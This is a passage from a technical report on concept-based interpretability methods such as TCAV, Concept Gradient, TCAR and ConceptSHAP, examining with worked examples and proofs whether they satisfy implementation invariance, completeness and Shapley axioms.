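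Pahde and colleagues call the mean-difference CAV invariant under feature scaling, although their proof shows that it grows in proportion to the scaled feature. They scaled the activations, in one demonstration by a factor of 1,000, without adjusting the next layer. Their result concerns whether a CAV still points along the concept's true direction. Implementation invariance also requires the gradient to change in the opposite way, which it does when the next layer undoes the scaling.

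### A rescaling that moves a TCAV score from 1 to 0

The following example was calculated for this report. A layer has two units, and the class logit is z₁ − 0.5z₂, so the gradient is (1, −0.5) for every input. The average activations of the concept and comparison examples differ by m = (1, 1), and each set's covariance Σ is the identity matrix. Fisher's discriminant gives the normal vector Σ⁻¹m = (1, 1). Its dot product with the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive for every input, so the TCAV score is 1.

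Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The effects on the two kinds of CAV are as follows.

| Quantity | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the class score | (1, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) |
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Covariance within each set | diagonal (1, 1) | diagonal (100, 1) |
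| Discriminant normal | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Gradient times discriminant normal | 0.5 | 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49 |
| TCAV score, discriminant CAV | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times mean difference | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| TCAV score, mean-difference CAV | 1 | 1 |

With the discriminant CAV, TCAV would indicate that the concept always raises the class score in one network and always lowers it in the other. The classifier detects the concept equally well in both networks, because it gives every example the same score in each. A ReLU network permits this change, so the example proves that TCAV with an exactly refitted discriminant CAV violates reparameterisation invariance, and therefore strict implementation invariance.

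Scaling each CAV to length one, as TCAV does, doesn't help. The discriminant sensitivities become 0.354 and −0.488, which still have opposite signs.

With the mean-difference CAV scaled to unit length, the sensitivity is 0.354 in the original network and 0.050 in the rescaled one, because the vector's length before scaling grows from √2 to √101. The sign and the TCAV score don't change, but a user who compares the magnitudes would conclude that the concept matters about one-seventh as much in the rescaled network.

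### Classifiers with a penalty

Most CAVs come from classifiers that penalise large weights, and these CAVs need not follow either rule exactly. A layer often has far more units than the user has examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted CAVs to 60 concept images and 60 random ones, while the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, has 100,352 activations. With so few examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution, because larger weights always fit better. Σ also has no inverse. The penalty determines which of the many separating directions becomes the CAV.

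Ridge regression penalises the squared length of w. Its normal points along (Σ + λI)⁻¹m, where λ is the strength of the penalty in suitable units and I is the identity matrix. In the worked example, the original network's normal points along (1, 1) whatever the value of λ. In the rescaled network, the product with the gradient is

1/(100 + λ) − 0.5/(1 + λ),

which is negative for λ below 98 and positive above it (own calculation). A strong penalty turns the normal towards the mean difference, which gives the right sign here, so the TCAV score of the rescaled network depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the function F.

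A support vector machine can follow either rule. With one striped photograph at (1, 1) and one random photograph at (0, 0), the normal to its boundary points along the line between them. Multiplying the first unit by 10 turns the normal from (1, 1) to (10, 1), as it does the mean difference. In the invented zebra classifier, the striped photographs lie at (8, 4) and (4, 7), the random ones lie at (5, 0) and (1, 3), and all four touch the margin. After the same rescaling, the widest-margin boundary still passes between the photographs in the same place, so the normal instead follows the inverse transpose and turns from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.07, 1.00). The sensitivity of the zebra at (9, 6) rises from −0.4 to 0.98, and the TCAV score rises from 0.75 to 1 (own calculation). With the mean difference, that zebra's product is −2 in both networks and the score stays at 0.75.

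Rotating the layer does not change the squared length of w, so support vector machines and ridge regression both respect rotations. Lasso respects only permutations, because it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which depends on the axes. Scaling all units by a common factor c is harmless for a hard-margin support vector machine, but in ridge regression it has the same effect as dividing λ by c².

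### Beyond changes of coordinates

The mean-difference product is invariant under more maps than the formula with A shows. Suppose an affine map, z̃ = Bz + b, takes one layer's activations to another's, and h(z) = h̃(Bz + b). Then ∇h = Bᵀ∇h̃ and m̃ = Bm, so the products are equal even if B has no inverse (own derivation). For example, the product is the same at the layers before and after a convolution, provided no ReLU lies between them.

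The same argument covers an added unit with no outgoing effect, since dropping that unit is a linear map back to the original layer. The class score's gradient with respect to the unit is zero, so the unit adds nothing to the product. A discriminant CAV is not invariant to such a unit. In the worked example, suppose a third unit is added with variance 1, a covariance of 0.8 with the first unit and none with the second, and an average that is 1.5 higher for concept examples. Fisher's normal changes from (1, 1) to about (−0.56, 1, 1.94), because the classifier now relies on the third unit and uses the first to correct for what they share. Although the network never uses the added unit, the sensitivity falls from 0.5 to −1.06 and the TCAV score from 1 to 0 (own calculation).

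The mean-difference CAV still fails strict implementation invariance. The networks N₁ and N₂ from the discussion of the axioms provide a counterexample (own calculation). Let the concept example be (1, 0.5) and the comparison example (0, 0). In N₁, whose hidden units are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), the mean difference is (1, 0.5). In N₂, the first hidden unit is ReLU(x₁ − 1), which is zero for both examples, so the mean difference is (0, 0.5). At the input (3, 1), the gradient with respect to the hidden units is (1, −1) in both networks, so the sensitivity is 0.5 in N₁ and −0.5 in N₂. For a class containing only this input, the TCAV score is therefore 1 in N₁ and 0 in N₂.

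Invariance also doesn't establish that the mean difference represents the intended concept. If the striped photographs are brighter than the random ones, m includes brightness in every coordinate system. Pahde and colleagues recommend the mean difference for measuring sensitivity but think classifiers may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. The two rules support this distinction, because w · z is unchanged when w is an exactly refitted normal, whereas m · z changes.

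Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity uses the same vector to measure the average sensitivity and the distance moved from the baseline. A change of coordinates preserves only the distance if that vector is a discriminant normal, w, and only the sensitivity if it is a mean difference, m. A mixed version would measure sensitivity along m and distance along w, and divide by w · m. Any invertible linear map preserves all three quantities (own derivation), but this does not show how well such a score would work.

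### Whitening the activations first

Whitening removes the units of measurement before any classifier sees the activations. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has variance 1 and no two units are correlated. Let Σ̃ = AΣAᵀ be the covariance after a change of coordinates, and consider the matrix Q = Σ̃^(−1/2) A Σ^(1/2), which carries the original network's whitened activations to the new network's. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives

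QQᵀ = Σ̃^(−1/2) (AΣAᵀ) Σ̃^(−1/2) = I,

so Q is a rotation or reflection. Any classifier that respects rotations, including a support vector machine, then finds the same direction in both networks. The gradient, taken with respect to the whitened activations, rotates with it, and their product stays the same (own derivation). Lengths survive too, so scaling the CAV to length one no longer causes trouble. In the worked example, whitening divides the enlarged unit by 10 and restores the original coordinates. The unit-length sensitivity is 0.354 in both networks.

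Whitening requires an invertible covariance matrix. For a layer of 100,352 units, that takes at least 100,353 images, and no unit can be constant across them. The images don't need concept labels, but both networks must use the same images. Adding λI to make the matrix invertible brings back the dependence on units, because AΣAᵀ + λI is not A(Σ + λI)Aᵀ. Whitening also doesn't help with N₁ and N₂, because their hidden layers hold different information.

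Language models have the same ambiguity in their last layer. The model scores each possible next token by the product λ · γ, where λ is a vector for the preceding text and γ is a vector for the token. Replacing λ with Aλ and every γ with A⁻ᵀγ leaves all scores unchanged but changes the angles between token vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Its practical version multiplies two directions γ and γ′ as γᵀC⁻¹γ′, where C is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. Under the change of coordinates, C⁻¹ becomes AC⁻¹Aᵀ, so the matrices cancel and the product stays the same (own calculation). This product amounts to whitening with the vocabulary instead of a set of images, and it has the same limitation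 of covering linear maps but not every equivalent network.

### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues argue that dividing by the squared length of the concept's gradient corrects for scale. Their example is a network with output y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, where the concepts are the two input features. The first layer divides x₀ by 100 and the next multiplies it by 100. At the first layer's output, the gradient of y is (10, 1) and the gradient of the concept x₀ is (100, 0). Dividing their dot product by the length of the concept's gradient, as TCAV does, gives 10. Dividing by the squared length gives 0.1, which is the true derivative. The concept x₁ scores 1 either way, so TCAV's normalisation overstates the importance of x₀, scoring it ten times as high as x₁ when it is a tenth as important.

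Bai and colleagues add that Concept Gradient is correct at every layer of this network. This is because each concept depends on a single unit, whose scale cancels. But for the concept x₀ + x₁, the score is 0.55 at the input and about 0.10 at the layer where x₀ is small (own calculation). In the worked example, even the sign changes. With the concept function c = z₁ + z₂, Concept Gradient is 0.5/2 = 0.25 in the original network. In the rescaled network, the same concept is c = 0.1z₁ + z₂, and the score is −0.49/1.01 ≈ −0.485.

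This happens because there is usually more than one way to increase a concept. For example, one can raise z₁ + z₂ by one unit by increasing z₁, z₂ or both, and each option has a different effect on the class score. Bai and colleagues prove that every such change in the activations equals the pseudo-inverse of the concept's gradient plus an arbitrary term that does not affect the concept. They set that term to zero, which selects the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on the units of the activations.

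Scoring enough concepts jointly removes this freedom. If the class score's gradient is a linear combination of the concepts' gradients, and these are linearly independent, the joint version of Concept Gradient returns the coefficients of that combination, which stay the same under any invertible linear map. In the worked example, adding the concept z₂ gives scores of 1 for z₁ + z₂ and −1.5 for z₂ in both networks (own calculation). However, Bai and colleagues found that scoring each concept separately agreed better with human labels, and they mainly use that version. They also report that the choice of normalisation made little difference on real networks, probably because extreme differences of scale are rare after training.

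Concept Gradient satisfies strict implementation invariance if the user computes it at the input and the concept function c does not depend on the explained network. The score is then ∇c · ∇F/‖∇c‖², which depends on the network only through the function F that it computes. However, users normally obtain c by fine-tuning a copy of the explained network, so two equivalent networks with different weights may lead to different concept functions. A user could avoid this by training one separate concept model and using it for every network.

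TCAV applied at the input would be strictly invariant for the same reason, but a CAV fitted to raw pixels can only represent concepts that a weighted sum of pixels can detect, which excludes most concepts of interest.

### Concept regions and symmetries of the input

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that Concept Activation Regions are invariant under isometries, which are maps that preserve the distance between every pair of points, such as rotations, reflections, permutations and shifts. The proof requires a radial kernel, a measure of similarity that depends only on distance. A common choice is exp(−(γd)²), where d is the distance between two activations and γ is a width setting. Because an isometry preserves distances, it also preserves these similarities. The support vector classifier's weights and threshold depend only on these similarities, so every input stays on the same side of the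 boundary as before. The TCAR score, which is the share of a class inside the region, is therefore unchanged.

The result does not hold when units are rescaled unequally. For example, with a striped photograph at (1, 0), a random one at (0, 2) and a zebra at (0, 0), the zebra is nearer to the striped photograph and so lies inside the striped region. Multiplying the first unit by 10 moves the striped photograph to (10, 0), and the zebra is now nearer to the random one. If this zebra is the only example in its class, the class's TCAR score falls from 1 to 0 (own calculation). The result still holds when all units are scaled equally and γ shrinks in proportion, but if γ stays fixed, the boundary can move.

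A flat boundary from Fisher's discriminant would do better because it moves with the points under every invertible linear map, so the share of a class on the concept's side stays the same. TCAV still fails with this boundary because it multiplies the normal by a gradient, while TCAR uses only which side of the boundary an activation is on.

The 2023 paper by Crabbé and van der Schaar studies a different invariance, in which the network stays fixed and the input changes. For example, if a heartbeat classifier gives the same output when a recording starts a moment later, the concepts it detects should not change either. They prove that a concept classifier satisfies this if the layer it uses is unaffected by the shift. If the layer's activations shift along with the recording, a concept classifier fitted to the unshifted examples can fail. Refitting it to shifted examples would restore the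 original outputs, as it would after a permutation of units, so such a failure does not show a violation of reparameterisation invariance (own derivation).

They also propose a general repair, averaging the explanation over all the symmetries. This could also work across equivalent networks when the set of symmetries is finite, such as the possible orderings of a layer's units. It doesn't extend directly to rescaling, because scale factors range over all positive numbers and no distribution gives them all equal weight.

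### Relevance propagation and canonisation

Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats individual hidden units as concepts. It applies layer-wise relevance propagation but passes relevance backwards only through chosen units, which produces a separate heat map for each concept. In a simple form of the propagation rule, unit j receives the share aⱼwⱼₖ/Σⱼaⱼwⱼₖ of the relevance of unit k in the next layer, where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight between the two units.

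N₁ and N₂ show the problem again at the input (3, 1) (own calculation). In N₁ the hidden values are 3 and 1 with weights 1 and −1, so the weighted sum is 2 and the hidden units receive relevance scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In N₂ the hidden values are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 1, and the units receive 2 and −1. Each hidden unit depends on one input feature and passes its relevance to that feature, so the map for the first hidden unit gives x₁ a score of 1.5 in N₁ and 2 in N₂.

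The rule is linear in the relevance it distributes, so the concept maps for all the units of a layer add up to the ordinary map. If two equivalent networks have different ordinary maps, at least some of their concept maps must differ too, which also violates implementation invariance (own derivation).

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* addresses this with the canonisation described earlier, mainly by merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer. In a trained network, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a weight and adds a constant. For example, a layer that computes 2x, followed by normalisation with mean 1, standard deviation 2, weight 3 and constant 0.5, becomes 3(2x − 1)/2 + 0.5 = 3x − 1. In DenseNets, where a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next linear layer,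 the method first swaps the normalisation and the ReLU and adjusts the ReLU's threshold. The paper reports that canonisation generally improved explanations on the architectures it tested, though the effect depended on the aspect of quality measured.

Canonisation leaves the scores of N₁ and N₂ different because neither network contains batch normalisation. It also has little effect on CAVs, because the merged layer outputs the same activations as the normalisation layer did, so a CAV fitted there does not change.

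Relevance propagation is invariant to rescaling a unit, a change that can reverse a TCAV score. Multiplying the unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves each product aⱼwⱼₖ unchanged, and the unit's own inputs keep the same shares of its relevance. Mixing the units, however, changes the concepts themselves.

### Methods against transformations

In the table, "yes" means the score stays the same for every network and every set of examples, with all random draws fixed. "No" means a counterexample exists. The TCAV entries refer to the share of sensitivities that are positive, not to their size. The entries in the table are this report's own derivations, except where the text above names a proof.

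| Method | Permuting units | Rotating the layer | Rescaling units separately | Any invertible linear map | Adding a unit with no outgoing effect | Any equivalent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, exactly refitted discriminant CAV | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TCAV, support vector machine or ridge | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TCAV, lasso | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| TCAV, mean-difference CAV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
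| TCAV, support vector machine on whitened activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the covariance has an inverse | No | No |
| Concept Gradient at a hidden layer, one concept | Yes | Yes | Only if the concept depends on one unit | No | Only if the concept function ignores the new unit | No |
| Concept Gradient at the input, concept function independent of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
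| TCAR, radial kernel of fixed width | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TCAR, exactly refitted flat boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Concept Relevance Propagation, simple rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

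## Proofs on completeness, linearity and the Shapley axioms

Implementation invariance compares the explanations of two networks, while completeness, linearity and the Shapley axioms restrict the scores within one explanation. The latter are easier to prove, but each proof concerns the particular quantity that the scores divide up, which for concept methods is often not the network's output.

### Two meanings of completeness

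Attribution completeness requires scores that add up to F(x) − F(x′), while model completeness requires concept values that suffice to recover the model's outputs. Papers often call either property "completeness", but neither implies the other (own derivation). Giving each of any three concepts a third of F(x) − F(x′) at every input satisfies attribution completeness, even if the concepts have nothing to do with the output. Conversely, if a network's output is the product of two concept values, those values satisfy model completeness because they determine the output exactly. But a method that scores each concept by the output it produces while the other is zero would give both concepts a score of zero, even when F(x) − F(x′) is not zero.

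The properties are connected when a method computes its scores from the concept values alone. If those scores add up to the change in output, then adding them recovers the output, so the concepts are model complete.

### TCAV scores

A TCAV score depends only on the signs of the concept sensitivities. Doubling the class score hₖ for every activation doubles F(x) − F(x′) but leaves every sensitivity's sign, and therefore every TCAV score, unchanged. If the TCAV scores summed to F(x) − F(x′) before the doubling, they no longer do afterwards, unless the difference was zero (own derivation). Multiplying all TCAV scores by a constant would not help, because the right constant would depend on the network and the input.

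The same example shows that TCAV violates linearity, which would require its scores to double. TCAV also violates linearity when one adds two models. Suppose two models share a hidden layer, and for every input the first has a sensitivity of 1 to a concept and the second has a sensitivity of −2. Their TCAV scores are 1 and 0, so linearity would require the sum of the models to have a score of 1. But the sum has a sensitivity of −1 for every input, so its TCAV score is 0.

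Concept sensitivity is linear in hₖ if the layer and the concept activation vector (CAV) stay fixed, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Concept sensitivity does not satisfy attribution completeness, because it is a rate of change at one point. As Schrouff and colleagues point out, a high sensitivity could accompany a rise in predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

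### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Integrated gradients turns a rate into an amount, and one can apply it to h between a baseline activation a′ and the actual activation a. It normally gives one score per neuron, but any full set of perpendicular unit directions e₁, …, e_d can replace the neurons as axes. Direction eⱼ then receives

((a − a′) · eⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∇hₖ(a′ + t(a − a′)) · eⱼ dt.

These scores also add up to hₖ(a) − hₖ(a′), because a dot product is the same in any set of perpendicular axes. Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, or ICS, takes the unit-length CAV v as the first axis and keeps only that score:

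ICS(a, a′) = ((a − a′) · v) × ∫₀¹ ∇hₖ(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt.

The method loses completeness because it discards the other directions. For the zebra at (5, 7) in the invented two-neuron network, ICS accounted for 6.88 of the 7-point rise in the class score. The remaining 0.12 comes from the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). A layer of 100,352 units has 100,351 such directions, and they may account for most of the change.

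Scoring more concepts does not usually recover the missing part, because CAVs are seldom perpendicular and their scores overlap. If a second concept in the example has the CAV (0, 1), its ICS is 7 and the two scores total 13.88 (own calculation).

A single concept's score can also exceed the total change in output. Schrouff and colleagues state that the projection onto the CAV has no guaranteed bound and that ICS therefore does not satisfy completeness, although they rarely saw values above 1 when they explained probabilities. Let d be the movement a − a′, w the average gradient along the path, and v the CAV. The output changes by d · w, while ICS is (d · v)(w · v). If d = (1, 1) and w = (1, −0.9), the output changes by 0.1, but a concept along the first axis scores 1 (own calculation).

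Replacing v with −v also leaves ICS unchanged, since both factors change sign. For a given baseline, "striped" and "not striped" therefore receive equal scores (own derivation). A positive score means that movement along the line joining these two concepts raised the class score. The sign of (a − a′) · v shows whether the input became more or less striped.

For two baselines, Schrouff and colleagues derive closed forms that avoid the integral. The first applies to the last hidden layer of a binary classifier whose output is the probability h(a) = σ(w · a + b), where w now stands for the final layer's weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The baseline is the nearest activation at which the probability is 0.5. The path from there to a runs along w, which gives

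ICS = (v · w/‖w‖)² × (h(a) − 0.5).

The squared factor is the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights. A concept with a cosine of 0.1 gets 1 per cent of the change, so a badly estimated CAV can make an important concept look negligible. The squared cosines add up to 1 over a full set of perpendicular directions, which restores completeness (own derivation).

The second closed form uses a "concept-forgetting" baseline, a′ = a − λv, which moves the activation a distance λ against the concept. All the movement is along v, so there is nothing in other directions to discard, and

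ICS = hₖ(a) − hₖ(a − λv).

For one concept, this is the change in output that attribution completeness requires. But each concept has its own baseline, so there is no common total to divide among several concepts. The result also depends on λ. Schrouff and colleagues note that a small λ makes all scores small, while a large λ can make every direction look relevant.

### What ConceptSHAP's scores add up to

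ConceptSHAP's scores add up by construction, but their total is the completeness score η. For a group S of concepts, Yeh and colleagues define it as

η(S) = (accuracy from the concepts in S − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of F − chance accuracy).

To obtain the first accuracy, they take the dot product of the activations with each concept vector, set values below a threshold to zero, and scale the result to length one. A small trained network then maps this back to activations, although in principle η uses the best possible mapping. Their film-review classifier had an accuracy of 0.9 and a completeness score of 0.97. With a chance accuracy of 0.5, the four concepts therefore preserved an accuracy of about 0.888 (own calculation).

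The Shapley formula given earlier is equivalent to adding the concepts one at a time, recording how much η rises as each one arrives, and averaging over all possible orders. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for a given η:

- *Efficiency:* the scores add up to η for the full set of concepts.
- *Symmetry:* if concepts i and j would raise η equally when joining any group that contains neither, they get equal scores.
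- *Dummy:* a concept that never changes η, whichever group it joins, gets zero.
- *Additivity:* the scores for a weighted sum of two completeness measures are the weighted sum of their scores.

Efficiency resembles attribution completeness, but it applies to accuracy over a dataset, not to a single prediction. It also requires η to be zero when there are no concepts. The reported scores for the four film-review concepts are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.901 rather than 0.97 (own calculation). Estimation errors for intermediate groups cannot explain the gap. When concepts are added one at a time, in any order, the intermediate values cancel and the increases in η sum to the difference between its values for all concepts and for none. Possible causes are a non-zero value for the empty set, separate estimates of η for the full set, or an approximate computation of the shares.

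The film reviews also show that a concept's ConceptSHAP score can differ from its effect on predictions. Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of each concept to the test reviews, whose average predicted score was 0.516 before this. Phrases from concept 1, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average to 0.103, while those from concept 2 lowered it only to 0.364. Yet concept 2 has the higher ConceptSHAP score, which Yeh and colleagues suggest is because it adds more accuracy by detecting mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. Phrases from concepts 3 and 4 raised the average to 0.594 and 0.678, but the ConceptSHAP scores of these concepts have the same sign as those of the negative concepts.

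Symmetry makes the scores depend on how the list of concepts is drawn up. If one concept alone reaches η = 0.8, adding an exact copy gives each a score of 0.4 (own calculation). For a classifier of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues found 70 concept vectors and removed near-duplicates, using a dot product of 0.95 as the cut-off, which left 53. A different cut-off could have changed the scores of the remaining concepts.

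The dummy axiom gives zero only to concepts that carry no useful information about the class. It differs from sensitivity (b), which gives zero to a feature the function ignores. Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes and one for grass, every zebra photograph has both, and no other photograph has either. The rest of the network uses only stripes. A translation from the grass reading can still set the stripes unit correctly, so η is 1 for stripes alone, for grass alone and for both. Each concept therefore gets a score of ½, even though the network ignores grass (own calculation).

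Additivity is not the same as linearity in the network. Doubling all class scores leaves the predicted classes and η unchanged, but linearity would require the concept scores to double (own derivation). Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score for each class and use additivity to ensure that the ConceptSHAP scores for the classes, weighted by the number of examples, average to the overall score.

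The Shapley value has an advantage over methods that examine concepts separately. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, the output depends on whether an odd number of m independent concepts is present. Any m − 1 of them predict the output no better than chance, while all m predict it perfectly, so only the last concept added raises η. Each concept is last in an equal share of the orders, which gives each a Shapley value of 1/m (own calculation). Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV may miss such concepts because it relies on first-order effects.

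### Completeness guarantees for concept autoencoders

To prove results about the outputs themselves, Kůr and colleagues compare the network with the predictor rebuilt from its concepts by the encoder E and decoder D:

F_A(x) = h(D(E(g(x)))).

They measure three errors, each as a root-mean-square difference over a chosen set of inputs. The *reconstruction error* compares g(x) with the decoded activations, and the *fidelity error* compares F(x) with F_A(x). The *model completeness error* is the smallest error with which any function of the concept values could predict F(x). They prove that

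model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of h, so the output of h never changes by more than L times the change in the activations. The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by h is one of the functions that could predict F(x) from the concept values. The second holds because the Lipschitz condition bounds the output error at each input, and squaring and averaging preserve the bound. For example, if h is a linear class score with weights (3, 4), then L is 5, and a reconstruction error of 0.2 guarantees a fidelity error of at most 1 (own calculation).

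This model completeness error places a stricter requirement than η on which outputs the concepts must recover. A rebuilt classifier could match the original's accuracy while misclassifying different pictures, which gives η = 1 but a non-zero fidelity error. But the model completeness error allows any function of the concept values, whereas η keeps the original h.

For attribution, Kůr and colleagues consider the decoded head H(c) = h(D(c)), where c is the list of concept values and H returns a single class score. Three rules assign a score to concept i:

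- *Insertion:* H with only concept i present, minus H with all concepts at zero.
- *Occlusion:* H with all concepts present, minus H with concept i set to zero.
- *Gradient-times-input:* the derivative of H with respect to concept i, times the value of concept i.

Each rule is linear in H if the concept values stay fixed (own derivation), but linearity alone does not guarantee that the scores sum to the change in H from the baseline. The table compares the three rules with the Shapley value for H(c₁, c₂) = c₁c₂ at the concept values (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0) (own calculations). Here c₁ could be stripes, c₂ horse shape and H a zebra score.

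| Rule | Stripes | Horse shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Actual output | – | – | 6 |

Insertion gives neither concept credit because neither produces a zebra score alone. Occlusion gives each concept full credit because removing either one eliminates the zebra score. With two concepts, the Shapley value is the average of these results, and for any number of concepts, the Shapley values add up to the change in H. Here they divide a prediction among the concepts, whereas ConceptSHAP divides η. Computing them exactly requires evaluating H for every group of concepts, and 50 concepts form over 10¹⁵ groups.

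The gap between the scores' total and the rebuilt output is the *additivity error*. Kůr and colleagues prove that

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error,

where the attribution error compares the baseline output plus the scores with the output of the original network. This is the triangle inequality, since the total can deviate from F_A, and F_A can deviate from F.

If H is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values, the additivity error is zero and all three rules give each concept its value times its weight. H is affine for many methods that explain a raw class score at the last hidden layer, because their decoders and the final layer are both affine. H is generally not affine when the output explained is a probability, because the softmax function that produces it is curved.

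ICE, a concept discovery method, decomposes the activations into non-negative concept values and displays each concept's average value, weight and contribution to the class score. The contributions and the final layer's constant add up exactly to the class score computed from the rebuilt activations. In a concept bottleneck model with an affine head, they add up to the model's actual class score, because the concept layer is part of the network and nothing has to be rebuilt. TCAV has no decoder, so these guarantees do not apply to it directly.

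For a curved H, the three rules satisfy a weaker bound. If the gradient of H changes at a rate of at most M, the additivity error is at most M times the root mean square of ‖c‖². In the product example, M is 1 and ‖c‖² is 13, so the bound is 13, while the actual error is 6 for all three rules (own calculation).

Kůr and colleagues tested how tight the bounds are on ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 images, fitted five kinds of autoencoder on half of them and measured the errors on the other half. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last block of convolutions. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the final layer is insensitive to, so the bound overestimates the fidelity error. Other predictors fitted to the concept values reduced the error by at most about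 9 per cent.

The four affine decoders had no additivity error beyond rounding. With the non-linear decoder, the curvature bound exceeded the actual attribution error by two to three orders of magnitude, too loose to be informative. The bound also does not strictly apply to this decoder, because its gradient jumps where a ReLU switches on, so no finite M exists (own derivation). The test used a value of M estimated from samples.

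Small errors do not make the concepts meaningful. If the encoder and decoder both leave the activations unchanged, each neuron counts as a concept and the reconstruction is perfect, but the explanation is as hard to understand as the layer itself. Kůr and colleagues also treat the meaning of concepts as something to evaluate separately.

### Axioms for scores that ignore the inside of the model

A different approach is to define concept importance without reading a hidden layer. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, start from a model's decision F(x), which is +1 or −1, a concept label c(x) between −1 and +1, and the probability p(x) of each example. They propose three axioms for a measure of the concept's influence:

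- *Linearity with respect to examples:* the measure is a sum of one term per example, and each term depends only on that example's F(x), c(x) and p(x).
- *Recursivity:* splitting an example into two with the same decision and concept label, whose probabilities add up to the original one, leaves the measure unchanged.
- *Similarity:* an example contributes more when F(x) and c(x) are close.

This linearity concerns examples, whereas linearity in the sense of Sundararajan and colleagues concerns sums of models. Recursivity requires an example's term to satisfy m(p₁ + p₂) = m(p₁) + m(p₂). For rational probabilities, this makes the term proportional to p, so the measure must have the form

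M = Σₓ p(x) · s(F(x), c(x)).

Similarity restricts s but does not fully determine it. Feng and colleagues choose three versions. The symmetric measure is the average of F(x)c(x). The class-conditioned measure is the average of c(x) among examples the model assigns to the class, which they interpret as the concept's *necessity*. The concept-conditioned measure is the average of F(x) among examples with the concept, which they interpret as the concept's *sufficiency*. The two conditional averages do not strictly satisfy the first axiom, because each example's contribution depends on how many others meet the condition (own derivation).

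Suppose 100 pictures include 20 of zebras, 20 of striped shirts and 60 with neither stripes nor zebras, and a model labels them all correctly. The necessity of stripes is 1, because every picture labelled "zebra" has stripes. Their sufficiency is 0, because half the striped pictures count as +1 and half as −1. The symmetric measure is 0.6, mostly because of the 60 unrelated pictures (own calculations).

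Like other black-box methods, all three measures satisfy strict implementation invariance, as long as the concept labels come from outside the network. But they record only co-occurrence, so they cannot show what a model relies on. If every zebra picture contains grass and no other picture does, a model that detects only grass gets the same scores for stripes as one that detects only stripes. Feng and colleagues use the measures to compare a logistic regression and a random forest, each 87 per cent accurate. They say the forest puts more weight on "tail" and less on "eye" when it predicts cats, but the measure shows only that "tail" is more frequent, and "eye" less frequent, among the pictures the forest labels as cats than among those the regression does.

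#### TCAV as necessity, completeness as sufficiency

Feng and colleagues also prove that two existing scores fit this scheme under certain conditions. For TCAV, they replace the share of inputs with positive concept sensitivity with the average sensitivity, and consider only the last layer. They assume that the activations g(x), the CAV v and the classifier's weights w all have length one, and that the model predicts the class only when g(x) · w exceeds a threshold θ close to 1. The activations of every input assigned to the class then point in almost the same direction as w, so the concept value g(x) · v is close to the concept sensitivity, w · v.

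To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, the theorem requires about 600 examples and a threshold of at least 0.99875. This is a strict condition, because the activations must lie within 2.9 degrees of w (own calculation). With a lower threshold, the two measures can differ widely. For example, if w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), θ = 0.5 and every activation in the class is (0.6, 0.8), the class-conditioned measure is 0.8 but the sensitivity is zero (own calculation). The theorem does not justify reading an ordinary TCAV score as a measure of necessity.

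The result about sufficiency concerns the accuracy in the completeness score, before the subtraction of chance, and not the shares that ConceptSHAP assigns. For one binary concept, with the model's own decisions in place of the true labels, this accuracy is

½ + ½ Σ |E[F(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ),

summed over the concept's presence (ℓ = 1) and absence (ℓ = −1). In the picture example, it is ½ + ½ × (0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.8. One could do equally well by always answering "not a zebra". Because the formula uses absolute values, it also gives a perfect 1 to a concept that is present in exactly those pictures the model does not assign to the class (own calculations). It measures whether knowing about the concept suffices to predict the decision, which is weaker than the claim that the concept's presence is sufficient for the class.

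### An axiom may hold for the surrogate and not for the model

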